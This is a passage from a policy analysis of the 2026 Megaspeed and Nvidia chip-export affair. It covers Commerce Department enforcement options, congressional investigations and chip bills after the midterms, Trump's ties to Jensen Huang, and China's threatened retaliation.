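| Notice to a seller | BIS | Required a licence only from the companies that received the notice |
| Temporary denial order | BIS | Barred Megaspeed from receiving American-controlled goods for up to 180 days, with the option to renew |
| Civil case | BIS, with a judge if the company contests it | Led to a fine or a ban on exports after BIS proved a violation |
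| Criminal case | Justice Department and the courts | Led to prison or fines after a conviction |

Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have made the most difference, because the restrictions would have covered server makers as well as Nvidia. If BIS had listed both Megaspeed and its subsidiary in June 2025, Aivres would have needed a licence for the Blackwell order that the subsidiary recorded the next month. The listing would not have brought back chips already in Malaysia, but it would have made replacement parts and new software for them harder to get.

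A notice to sellers, like the one that restricted the H20 in 2025, would have been quicker because it does not need a committee vote. BIS reportedly sent TSMC such a notice in November 2024 to stop shipments of some AI chips to Chinese customers. But BIS would have had to notify every likely supplier. BIS can also send a seller a milder warning that a particular customer raises red flags. The warning does not oblige the seller to get a licence, but it makes it very hard for the seller to claim later that it suspected nothing.

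BIS can add a company to the Entity List on the basis of specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the company poses a significant risk of acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Its other two measures require more evidence. To issue a temporary denial order, BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. To impose a fine, it must prove that a violation occurred.

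### What it means to hold the pen

Under the export regulations, the End-User Review Committee decides on listings, though Bessent's account makes this one sound like Commerce's decision alone. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy are permanent members. The Treasury joins when appropriate, and the US Trade Representative has no vote. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule adding Megaspeed attributes the decision to the committee.

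Adding a company takes a majority vote. If State and Defense were in favor and only the four permanent members voted, they needed one more vote. If the Treasury had also voted in favor, they would have had three of five votes. The Energy Department's position is not public.

Any member can propose a company. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. In practice Commerce has more power than its single vote gives it, because it circulates the proposals and publishes the final rule. But the other departments had a formal way to force a decision, and nothing in the public record shows that they used it. Bessent has not said whether the Treasury ever asked for a vote or took the matter to Trump.

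### Staff, money and penalties

BIS is small for an agency that oversees exports worldwide. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, roughly half of what the administration has requested for 2027. BIS had between 500 and 600 staff in 2025 and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could hardly have checked tens of thousands of chips at Megaspeed's sites while handling the region's other cases.

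This shortage could explain why BIS took until June 2025 to inspect a company it began investigating in 2024. It is a poor explanation for the delay after the inspection, because listing a company at that point requires little further work abroad. Commerce acted quickly once the affair became public. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported the listing ten days after Bessent's interview.

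BIS has also penalized large companies. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to pay BIS about $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Both penalties were smaller than the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, and none of the three cases was about AI chips.

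The joint statement says that penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but gives no amounts. Seagate's penalty under Biden was $300 million, so an eighteen-fold increase in the total would bring it to at least $5.4 billion. The departments were probably comparing something else, such as average penalties.

Megaspeed was not the only company BIS left off the Entity List, which is the strongest evidence that the obstacle was a policy choice. Curi and Caputo checked the Federal Register and found that, as of November 11, 2026, Commerce had not added any company to the list in more than a year. Rogelberg cites a June Reuters report that Lutnick had held off listing more than 100 companies, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A general freeze suggests that the administration was more concerned with protecting its trade truce with China than with protecting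 one Nvidia customer, but it doesn't rule out that Nvidia also asked for help and got it.

### Warren's demand for records

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, has made two different requests for records. Only the first, which she made before the allegations, is known to be backed by a legal right to the records.

On July 23, 2026, Warren wrote to Kessler under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to request documents about a January 2025 rule for foundries, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Foundries are companies, such as TSMC, that make chips designed by others. BIS wrote the rule after Huawei used an intermediary to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC. It requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they carry out certain checks.

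Warren argued that the rule had depended on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion rule. She wrote that when the Trump administration said it would stop enforcing the Diffusion rule, it reopened the gap that Huawei had used. She also said that Kessler had failed to confirm whether BIS was still enforcing the worldwide requirement.

The provision, section 1761(h) of the act (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)), generally keeps licence applications and investigation files confidential. But BIS must make any information obtained under the export regulations available to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chair or ranking member asks.

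Without such a law, a ranking member's letter is only a request. The minority cannot normally issue subpoenas, and the Justice Department argued in a 2017 opinion that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee gives it to them. Under the 2018 act, Warren does not need a vote or the chair's consent. Representative Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has the same right. He and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick to provide documents by December 1, including Commerce's communications with Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

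The right covers "information obtained", which clearly includes Nvidia's licence applications and the sales records that BIS requested in May 2025, and probably the results of the Megaspeed inspection. It is much less clear that the term includes a note of a phone call between Kessler and Teter, Rubio's memo or a message from Lutnick to the White House, since officials did not collect these under the export regulations. Warren could therefore learn a lot about Megaspeed's chips without finding out why nobody listed the company. She also could not publish confidential business information unless the full committee decided that keeping it secret was against the national interest.

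Her second request, dated November 11, covers the internal records that the act might not reach. Raw Story's *Senators fire opening shot at Trump aides* (2026) identifies Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as the other senator behind it. They wrote to Lutnick, Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, mainly asking them to preserve records rather than hand them over. The list includes:

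- intelligence assessments of Alice Huang and Megaspeed, and any discussion of whether to warn Nvidia
- notes and transcripts of Huang's conversations with Trump
- records of why Commerce transferred, suspended or ended its investigation
- results of chip inventories in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and elsewhere

The senators wanted each office to confirm in writing by November 17 that it had issued preservation orders. A day after the senators' letter, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, whose committees oversee tariffs, asked Lutnick to preserve records about Nvidia's licences and the 25% charge on H200 sales. Wyden and Neal allege in their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) that some approved Chinese buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

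Neither Commerce nor Warren appears to have announced a reply to the July demand or the November letter. The 2018 act sets no penalty if Commerce refuses, and it does not say that a ranking member can sue. The nearest precedent is a lawsuit under a 1928 law that lets small groups of committee members request information from federal agencies. House Democrats sued in 2017 for records about Trump's hotel in Washington, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue. They dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court then threw out the appeals court's ruling.

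Warren's position will improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, as The Business Times reported. If she becomes chair of the Banking Committee, as Raw Story expects, she could use her party's majority there to seek subpoenas. But the law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas largely excludes executive officials who refuse on the government's behalf. She might get further by delaying nominations, because the committee handles nominees for Kessler's post and other senior positions at BIS.

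## Congress after the allegations and the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, five days after The New York Times first reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. The new members would not take their seats until January, so Republicans had two more months to run the committees and finish the defense bill.

### The result in each chamber

Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans and will hold at least 54 of 100, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). The Associated Press estimated that they had won about 255 of the 435 House seats. The Senate gains came in Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina and South Carolina, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

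There is little sign that AI affected the result, and no poll appears to have measured whether it did. Mesa attributes the result to Trump's erratic leadership and strong Democratic candidates. James Talarico, who won the Texas seat, campaigned on everyday costs and the influence of wealthy political donors. Some voters may have had technology billionaires in mind, but that is very different from voting on chip exports.

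The allegations against Huang probably came too late to affect the midterms much. Many people had already voted by October 29, and the most serious reports and Huang's admission came after election day.

### Who would run the committees

Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, although their colleagues have to approve them.

| Committee | Chair in November 2026 | Likely chair from January 2027 | Role in the chip debate |
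|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott | Elizabeth Warren | Export controls |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast | Gregory Meeks | Export controls |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford | Jim Himes | Classified material on Alice Huang |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker | Jack Reed | Defense bill |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith | Defense bill |

The House would also have to decide whether to renew the select committee on China, chaired by John Moolenaar, because select committees of this kind last only one Congress.

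The change mattered more for investigations than for the bills. In *Nvidia could face more scrutiny by new Congress*, Hess (2026) expected a Democratic majority to examine the company more closely. Democrats would choose the witnesses and control the subpoenas, and they had more reason than Republicans to ask what Trump had known. But Mast and Meeks already agreed on the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Warren was its main Democratic supporter in the Senate.

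A chip bill would also be easier to pass in the new Congress. If every Democrat voted for it, six Republican senators would be enough to end debate, compared with 13 in the outgoing Senate. Overriding a veto would take 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives.

The sponsors still wanted to act before January, when unfinished bills would expire with the old Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee would then have to approve all three again. The next defense bill was about a year away, and Trump could veto a separate chip bill without holding up military pay. Mast would also lose the chairmanship that had let him move the bills through committee.

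Public attention could also fade. In a mid-November television interview, Moolenaar said it was important not to "let up on the gas pedal" over the next few weeks, according to *ICYMI* (2026) from the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He also argued that companies needed certainty and that only an act of Congress would keep the controls in place from one administration to the next.

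### The first demands, November 5 to 10

Two days after the election, Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford wrote to Jensen Huang asking for a closed-door briefing on November 18 about his dealings with Alice Huang and about Nvidia's protections against espionage. They gave him until November 11 to accept or suggest another date, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). Their announcement called Alice Huang a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", although the press had so far reported only suspicions. It did not mention any legislation.

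Berkowitz reported that Senator Chris Coons responded to the November 6 reports by promising that Congress would investigate. He too called for an inquiry rather than a particular law.

In a joint statement on November 9, Senators Warren and Banks cited the allegations in calling for the AI OVERWATCH Act to pass in the defense bill. They said that Huang's "confirmation of a relationship with a suspected spy" made their concerns more urgent, The Straits Times reported, although his published email had not named the woman. They also alleged that since March, when they requested a review of Nvidia's licences, the company had received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. Some of the buyers reportedly had links to the Chinese military, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

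The two senators also wanted the Commerce Department to close loopholes immediately. This was a faster option than legislation because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without a vote in Congress.

On November 10, Schumer called on Congress to pass all three bills. He also wanted officials to brief both chambers' intelligence committees at once about suspected Chinese attempts to get information from American AI companies, including Nvidia, IANS reported. He had already sponsored the MATCH Act in April and pressed Trump on chip sales in a September speech covered in *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026). He pressed Trump again at a news conference with Warren and Senator Andy Kim on September 23, Roll Call reported.

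In November Schumer also attacked the president, saying Trump had been defending Huang "when he ought to be defending our national security", according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026). That may have helped him with Democrats, but it made the bills look more like a rebuke to Trump, whereas Banks had spent months presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as support for the president's policy.

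### The leaders respond to the resignation

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on November 12. That morning Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he was "in favor of limiting those exports" and that Congress was developing a consensus that this was important. He added that recent events "might change a few minds around here", according to Morgan (2026) in *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*.

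As Speaker, Johnson would have a say in the defense bill's final text, but he did not name a chip bill and said only that "we'll see where that goes". Even if he wants fewer chips to reach China, he could object to a particular measure, such as one that gave Congress power over a Republican president's export licences.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said the same day that a Senate investigation of Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy "would make sense". He also warned against making assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted a classified briefing for members and said that Meeks and Himes were leading his party's inquiries.

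That evening the three House chairs toughened their demands, now seeking a transcribed interview with Huang on December 1, which would give them a word-for-word record that a briefing might not. They also asked to interview Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2, and Mast invited BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to a hearing on December 3.

The three chairmen also called on Congress to "immediately pass" four bills as part of the defense bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Three were the bills already in the Senate's package. The fourth was the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centers abroad. This bill fits the known facts about Megaspeed better than the others, because the company's documented business with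 Alibaba was renting out computing power. By then, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### The summonses and the subpoena threat

Scott also sent letters on November 12 asking Huang to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear on December 10. He wanted both to testify in public, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). Pringle (2026) reported in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* that the committee was prepared to subpoena them if they refused. Moolenaar had made a similar threat on behalf of the House committees if Huang did not agree to a date.

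A House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, so Huang could have tried to delay a dispute over the threatened subpoena into January. But the new Democratic majority could have issued another one, and refusing to comply would have hurt Nvidia while it needed export licences from Washington.

On November 17, the three chairs announced that Huang and Teter had voluntarily agreed to the House interviews (Select Committee on the CCP, *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). Scott then said that Huang and Lutnick had agreed to appear before his committee, hopefully before Christmas (Stanciuc, *‘We want to know why’*, 2026).

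On November 19 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to invite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent so that senators could question him together with Lutnick and Kessler. Scott said he would be happy to arrange it, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). A joint hearing would have made it harder for Bessent and Lutnick to blame each other's departments for the delay in restricting Megaspeed. Lutnick's appearance remained in dispute until early December, when the committee subpoenaed him and he agreed to a public hearing on December 17, according to Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026).

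Members might have to vote on the chip bills before they had all the answers. The previous year, negotiators released their compromise defense bill on December 7. If they kept a similar schedule, Huang would testify before the text was settled, but Lutnick would not explain Commerce's handling of Megaspeed until afterward.

### After Huang's return

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford responded that the board's "brief internal investigation" did not remove the security threats or answer their questions, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026). Huang and Teter had confirmed they would still attend the interviews.

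Schumer warned that Democrats would use "their full power" to investigate the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives, Walker and Lotz reported. He also promised to keep working with Republicans on policies to stop powerful technology from reaching China's military, but this time he did not name the bills.

The next day Schumer accused Huang on X of having "shipped extremely advanced chips to China, violating US export control law", according to AsiaOne's *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026). The public evidence does not support a claim that direct. Nvidia had licences for its H20 and H200 sales to China, and nobody has shown that Huang knew of illegal shipments through Megaspeed or anyone else.

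Some Republicans also sounded ready for a long fight. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, a member of the Banking Committee, predicted that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several Republicans on the committee would "put the screws to these people", even if pressure from Trump weakened the wider party's interest. Senator Tom Cotton, the Chip Security Act's sponsor, called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg". Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that a bill might have a veto-proof majority. That was speculation, since neither chamber had voted on the bills and Republicans had not yet faced an explicit veto threat.

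Walker and Lotz wondered how willing Congress would be to pursue a wider investigation, given that the stock market had rallied on Huang's return.

### Who backed a bill and who did not

| Leader | Position on an inquiry | Position on the chip bills in November |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford | Sought interviews with Huang and Teter | Named four bills |
| Warren and Banks | Had sought a security review of Nvidia's licences in March | Named the AI OVERWATCH Act |
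| Schumer | Demanded briefings and promised investigations | Named three bills |
| Johnson | No public call reported | Favored limits but named no bill |
| Thune | Supported a Senate investigation | None reported |
| Jeffries | Wanted a classified briefing | None reported |
| Scott | Summoned Huang and Lutnick | None named in the summonses |

Johnson and Thune did not explain why they named no bill. Both had to get a contested defense bill through Congress, and the White House had opposed the chip measures in August, so they had good reason not to commit to a particular measure. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, seemed to be waiting for the FBI. He told Reuters that his committee would "have to act" when the FBI's investigation moved forward, but he did not say whether he meant hearings or legislation.

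Open opposition had come mainly from industry, which was now quieter. A spokeswoman for the Information Technology Industry Council would not discuss the situation at Nvidia, and Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters. No Republican leader in Congress appears to have publicly opposed adding the bills to the defense bill that month. Some may still have been against it, since opponents could wait for the private negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier.

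### Did the scandal change minds?

Most of the loudest supporters in November had wanted tighter controls before the allegations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the three bills by April, and the Senate's package had included them since July. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, responded to the news by saying it was time to get the bill, which was already well advanced, "across the finish line". The three House chairs named no bill on November 5 and four a week later, but Mast had already written one of the four and steered the three in the Senate package through his committee.

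Johnson is the prominent member most likely to have changed his position. Under his leadership, the House had left similar measures out of its defense bills in 2025 and 2026, and he now publicly favored limits, "especially in the light of recent developments". But his earlier personal view is not clear, and his remark about changing minds was a prediction. No prominent member is known to have switched in November from opposing one of the bills to supporting it.

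The scandal could still have helped the bills without changing any lawmaker's mind. A bill with plenty of votes can fail because party leaders have other priorities or do not want to upset the White House. Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, told Reuters it would now "be costly for the White House to back Nvidia" against Congress. Nvidia also went 11 days in the middle of the negotiations without its most effective advocate.

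The election makes it harder to isolate the scandal's effect. Republican sponsors were about to lose control of their committees and already had reason to hurry, and Democrats would have planned new investigations of the administration whatever Huang had done. There is therefore stronger evidence that the allegations made the bills more urgent than that they changed lawmakers' views on chip exports.

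## The Trump administration's position and China's warning

As members of Congress called for the chip bills, President Donald Trump was preparing to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. His administration tightened the chip rules on the day he left for Asia. Four days later, he said he was still willing to sell China older chips.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump had visited Beijing in May, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, while talks on trade and military matters continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Senate Democrats used the visit to accuse Trump of bargaining away export controls. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern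 history", Roll Call reported. But Trump had allowed H200 sales to China and dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule.

On November 13, before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, a senior official told reporters that "we do not negotiate American export controls", according to *Trump Open to Nvidia's Huang Return, Doubts China 'Spy'* (Mollman, 2026). Officials did not expect Trump to raise the allegations about Alice Huang with Xi, though Trump said three days later that he might. Jensen Huang, who had gone with Trump to China in May, was not on this trip.

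Trump left Washington on November 16. That day the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, and US officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Trump reached Shenzhen on November 18 after a stop in Manila, and Xi met him at the airport, which Chinese leaders rarely do. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI at dinner and that he might have mentioned Jensen Huang "just briefly", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026).

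The formal talks took place the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new chip rule, sat beside Trump. China said afterward that the two sides would draw up a plan for "strategic stability" and cooperate more on AI and drug control. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) mentions no agreement on chips. The first official accounts gave no start date for planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's imports from the other.

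On November 20, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering easing the chip restrictions after meeting Xi. Trump answered, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). His answer left open whether the deal included chips.

The official's claim that the United States does not negotiate export controls is also hard to reconcile with its actions in 2025. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. In a trade truce that autumn, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

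### The case for selling some chips

The administration's main argument is that chip sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code. Lutnick made this argument on CNBC in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

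Trump made a related argument on November 20, saying that China can produce chips too and would supply itself if the United States refused to sell, AsiaOne reported. But China was already building its own chip industry while it could buy from Nvidia, and its government held back purchases of the H20 and H200 partly to avoid dependence. American sales might slow the move to Chinese chips, but only if Beijing lets companies buy enough American ones.

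The sales also bring the government some revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its October quarter. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million, roughly what the government collects from all sources in an hour. Nvidia then stopped the shipments, so this revenue may not continue.

A better argument is that a president who can approve or refuse chip sales can trade approval for minerals or farm purchases. But an export control is useful in bargaining only if the president is willing to relax it, which is hard to reconcile with treating it purely as a security measure.

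Trump also said on November 20, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He did not define "older", but the H200 clearly qualifies. Blackwell is no longer Nvidia's newest generation either, so he could eventually approve it without contradicting that statement. Bessent had described a stricter policy a week earlier, saying Trump did not want China to get any Nvidia chips above the H100. Most of what the public learned about Lutnick's views that autumn came from unnamed officials, who said he feared that blacklisting Megaspeed would damage relations with China.

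### Trump's relationship with Huang

Huang had unusual access to Trump, and some important decisions went Nvidia's way soon after they met, though others did not.

| Date | Contact | Related decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Huang met Trump | The government restricted the H20 in April |
| July 2025 | Huang met Trump at the White House | The administration agreed that month to license the H20 again |
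| December 3, 2025 | Huang said they had discussed export controls | Trump allowed H200 sales five days later |
| May 2026 | Huang joined Trump's trip to China | Blackwell chips remained restricted |
| October 8, 2026 | Trump gave Huang the National Medal of Science | None known |
| November 10, 2026 | Trump telephoned Huang | Commerce restricted remote access six days later |

Two people briefed on the November call told The New York Times that Trump had urged Jensen Huang to keep fighting for his job, according to *Trump urged Nvidia's Jensen Huang to fight on* (2026). The same account says that Trump had received at least two warnings about Alice Huang, in late 2025 and in the spring of 2026. This may explain why earlier reports differed on when he found out. Trump's own statements are hard to reconcile. On November 9 he said he had learned of the matter "not too long ago", but on November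 18 he said, "I haven't heard that she was a spy."

Trump also owned at least $12 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). A Washington Post review put his holding at $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026, up from no more than $1.3 million at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). The estimate is wide because officials report their trades in broad dollar ranges.

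CNBC found that Trump's accounts made at least 103 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (EconoTimes, 2026). The accounts bought more Nvidia stock in September, weeks before the allegations became public. *Trump bought up to $323k of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts these purchases at up to US$265,000, while *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026) puts them at up to $380,000. Both amounts are small compared with the total holding.

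The White House said that independent financial institutions manage the investments and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. That addresses concerns about insider trading better than concerns about conflicts of interest, because Trump can still know what he owns when he makes policy. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Mollman that Trump or his appointees might pursue policies that raise the value of his stocks. The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents.

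Trump's push for Huang's return shows the problem more clearly than the licences do, because licensed sales to China were a tiny part of Nvidia's revenue. Tangermann (2026), in *Trump's Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal*, cites an estimate that Trump gained up to $15 million when Nvidia's shares rose after that push. If that estimate assumes he held $62 million in stock, the same percentage rise on $13 million would have earned him about $3 million. Tangermann also cites New York Times reporting on investments connecting two of Trump's sons to companies that benefit from Nvidia's success.

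Jensen Huang lobbied Trump, and Trump twice approved sales that Nvidia wanted. But Trump also charged Nvidia for those sales, kept Blackwell restricted, and had his own reasons to use chips in trade talks. No public evidence shows that Trump's investments determined a licensing decision, or that Alice Huang influenced US policy through Jensen Huang. The meetings make it reasonable to ask what Jensen Huang told Trump before the two approvals.

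### Why the White House's silence mattered

The White House had reportedly opposed the chip bills in August but had not publicly threatened a veto. After Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called for all three bills on November 10, Reuters asked the White House about the legislation and did not immediately get a response, AsiaOne reported.

Trump had not explicitly threatened a veto, which helped the sponsors in public. Republicans could vote for the bills without openly defying him, and Senator Jim Banks could keep presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as support for the president's policy. Trump's remark about older chips made that easier, since the bill would temporarily ban Blackwell sales but still let BIS license the H200. An explicit veto threat would have forced Republicans to choose between Trump and the bills, and would have given Speaker Mike Johnson a reason to keep the measures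 out of the defense bill.

The sponsors could not assume that the White House's silence meant consent. In 2025 the White House had worked privately against the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators then dropped. A private objection is also harder to answer than a public one, because the sponsors may not know which clause the White House wants changed.

The new rule on remote access let the administration argue that it was already closing the gaps and that Congress did not need to act. The sponsors could answer that Trump or a later president might reverse the rule, possibly as part of a deal with Xi.

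### What Beijing said, July to November

Beijing began objecting to the bills well before the scandal. In mid-July, after reports that the Senate's defense package contained all three, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang acknowledged that the defense bill was a domestic American matter. But he said Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in it, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains but announced no specific response.

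In November China rejected the claim that Alice Huang had spied for it, calling the allegations unsubstantiated. By November 13 it had also warned Washington against using the affair to justify new chip controls, according to CBS News' *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips* (2026). Euronews' *China warns US over chip curbs amid Nvidia row* (2026) reported that the dispute threatened to overshadow the meeting in Shenzhen.

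China's language became sharper after the United States issued the remote access rule. On November 17, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" in response (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). He also accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, since the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

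China's Commerce Ministry went further the same day, saying that the restrictions violated deals between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). It also asked for talks. Two days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, to keep conflicts from escalating. Beijing was probably keeping the threat available while avoiding a confrontation during a summit it was hosting.

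### What China could do in return

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. It also produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which manufacturers use in some specialized chips.

| Measure | Recent use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024, a day after new US chip controls | Buyers turned to third countries, and antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped |
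| Licences for some rare earths and magnets | April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs | Magnet exports in May fell by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week |
| Much wider controls on rare earths | October 2025, ten days after the US rule on companies owned by listed ones | Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then both governments suspended their measures |

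China had suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as part of the truce, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to China Money Network. China could restore the ban simply by letting the suspension lapse. It could also slow licences for rare earths without announcing a new rule, because the licensing system from April 2025 had stayed in force under the truce.

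These measures also hurt China, because buyers look for other suppliers and governments pay for new mines and factories. In July 2025, for example, the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. But new mines and factories take years to build, and a magnet shortage can stop a car factory in weeks.

China can also discourage its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, as it did with the H20. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Two months later Reuters reported that Beijing had told operators of new data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

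This seriously damaged Nvidia's business in China, but it would be a weak response to new US controls. Nvidia had already stopped shipping licensed data center chips there, so Beijing had few purchases left to block. Further limits would mainly hurt Chinese companies that still wanted the chips. Beijing could instead follow its preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia with a penalty, which would pressure the company without cutting off anyone's supply.

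### How much risk for the trade truce?

The deadline for extending the truce was January 10, 2027, weeks after Congress was likely to finish the defense bill. Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The bill could therefore reach Trump while the two governments were still negotiating.

China responded quickly to American technology controls in December 2024 and October 2025. But in November 2026 it received Trump warmly two days after the remote access rule and had announced no countermeasure by the end of the talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blames the latest restrictions on divisions inside the administration and sees Trump as its best option. That gives Xi a reason not to punish Trump for something Congress did.

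A law would worry Beijing more than an administration rule with the same content, because Trump could not give it up in a deal. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, expected Democrats to press for stricter controls once they took over Congress in January. If Beijing expects that too, it has less to gain from making concessions to Trump on chips, but more reason to secure other parts of a deal with him before January.

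The three bills pose different risks to the truce. The Chip Security Act would mostly affect smugglers, and the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would cover Blackwell chips that China already cannot buy legally. The MATCH Act is the most dangerous because it could stop Chinese factories from getting machines, parts and repairs they now depend on. The House committee's version, however, would give allied governments at least 240 days to act before Washington imposed its own controls on their equipment. China would have time to bargain or stockpile before the bill took full effect, and could threaten the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States.

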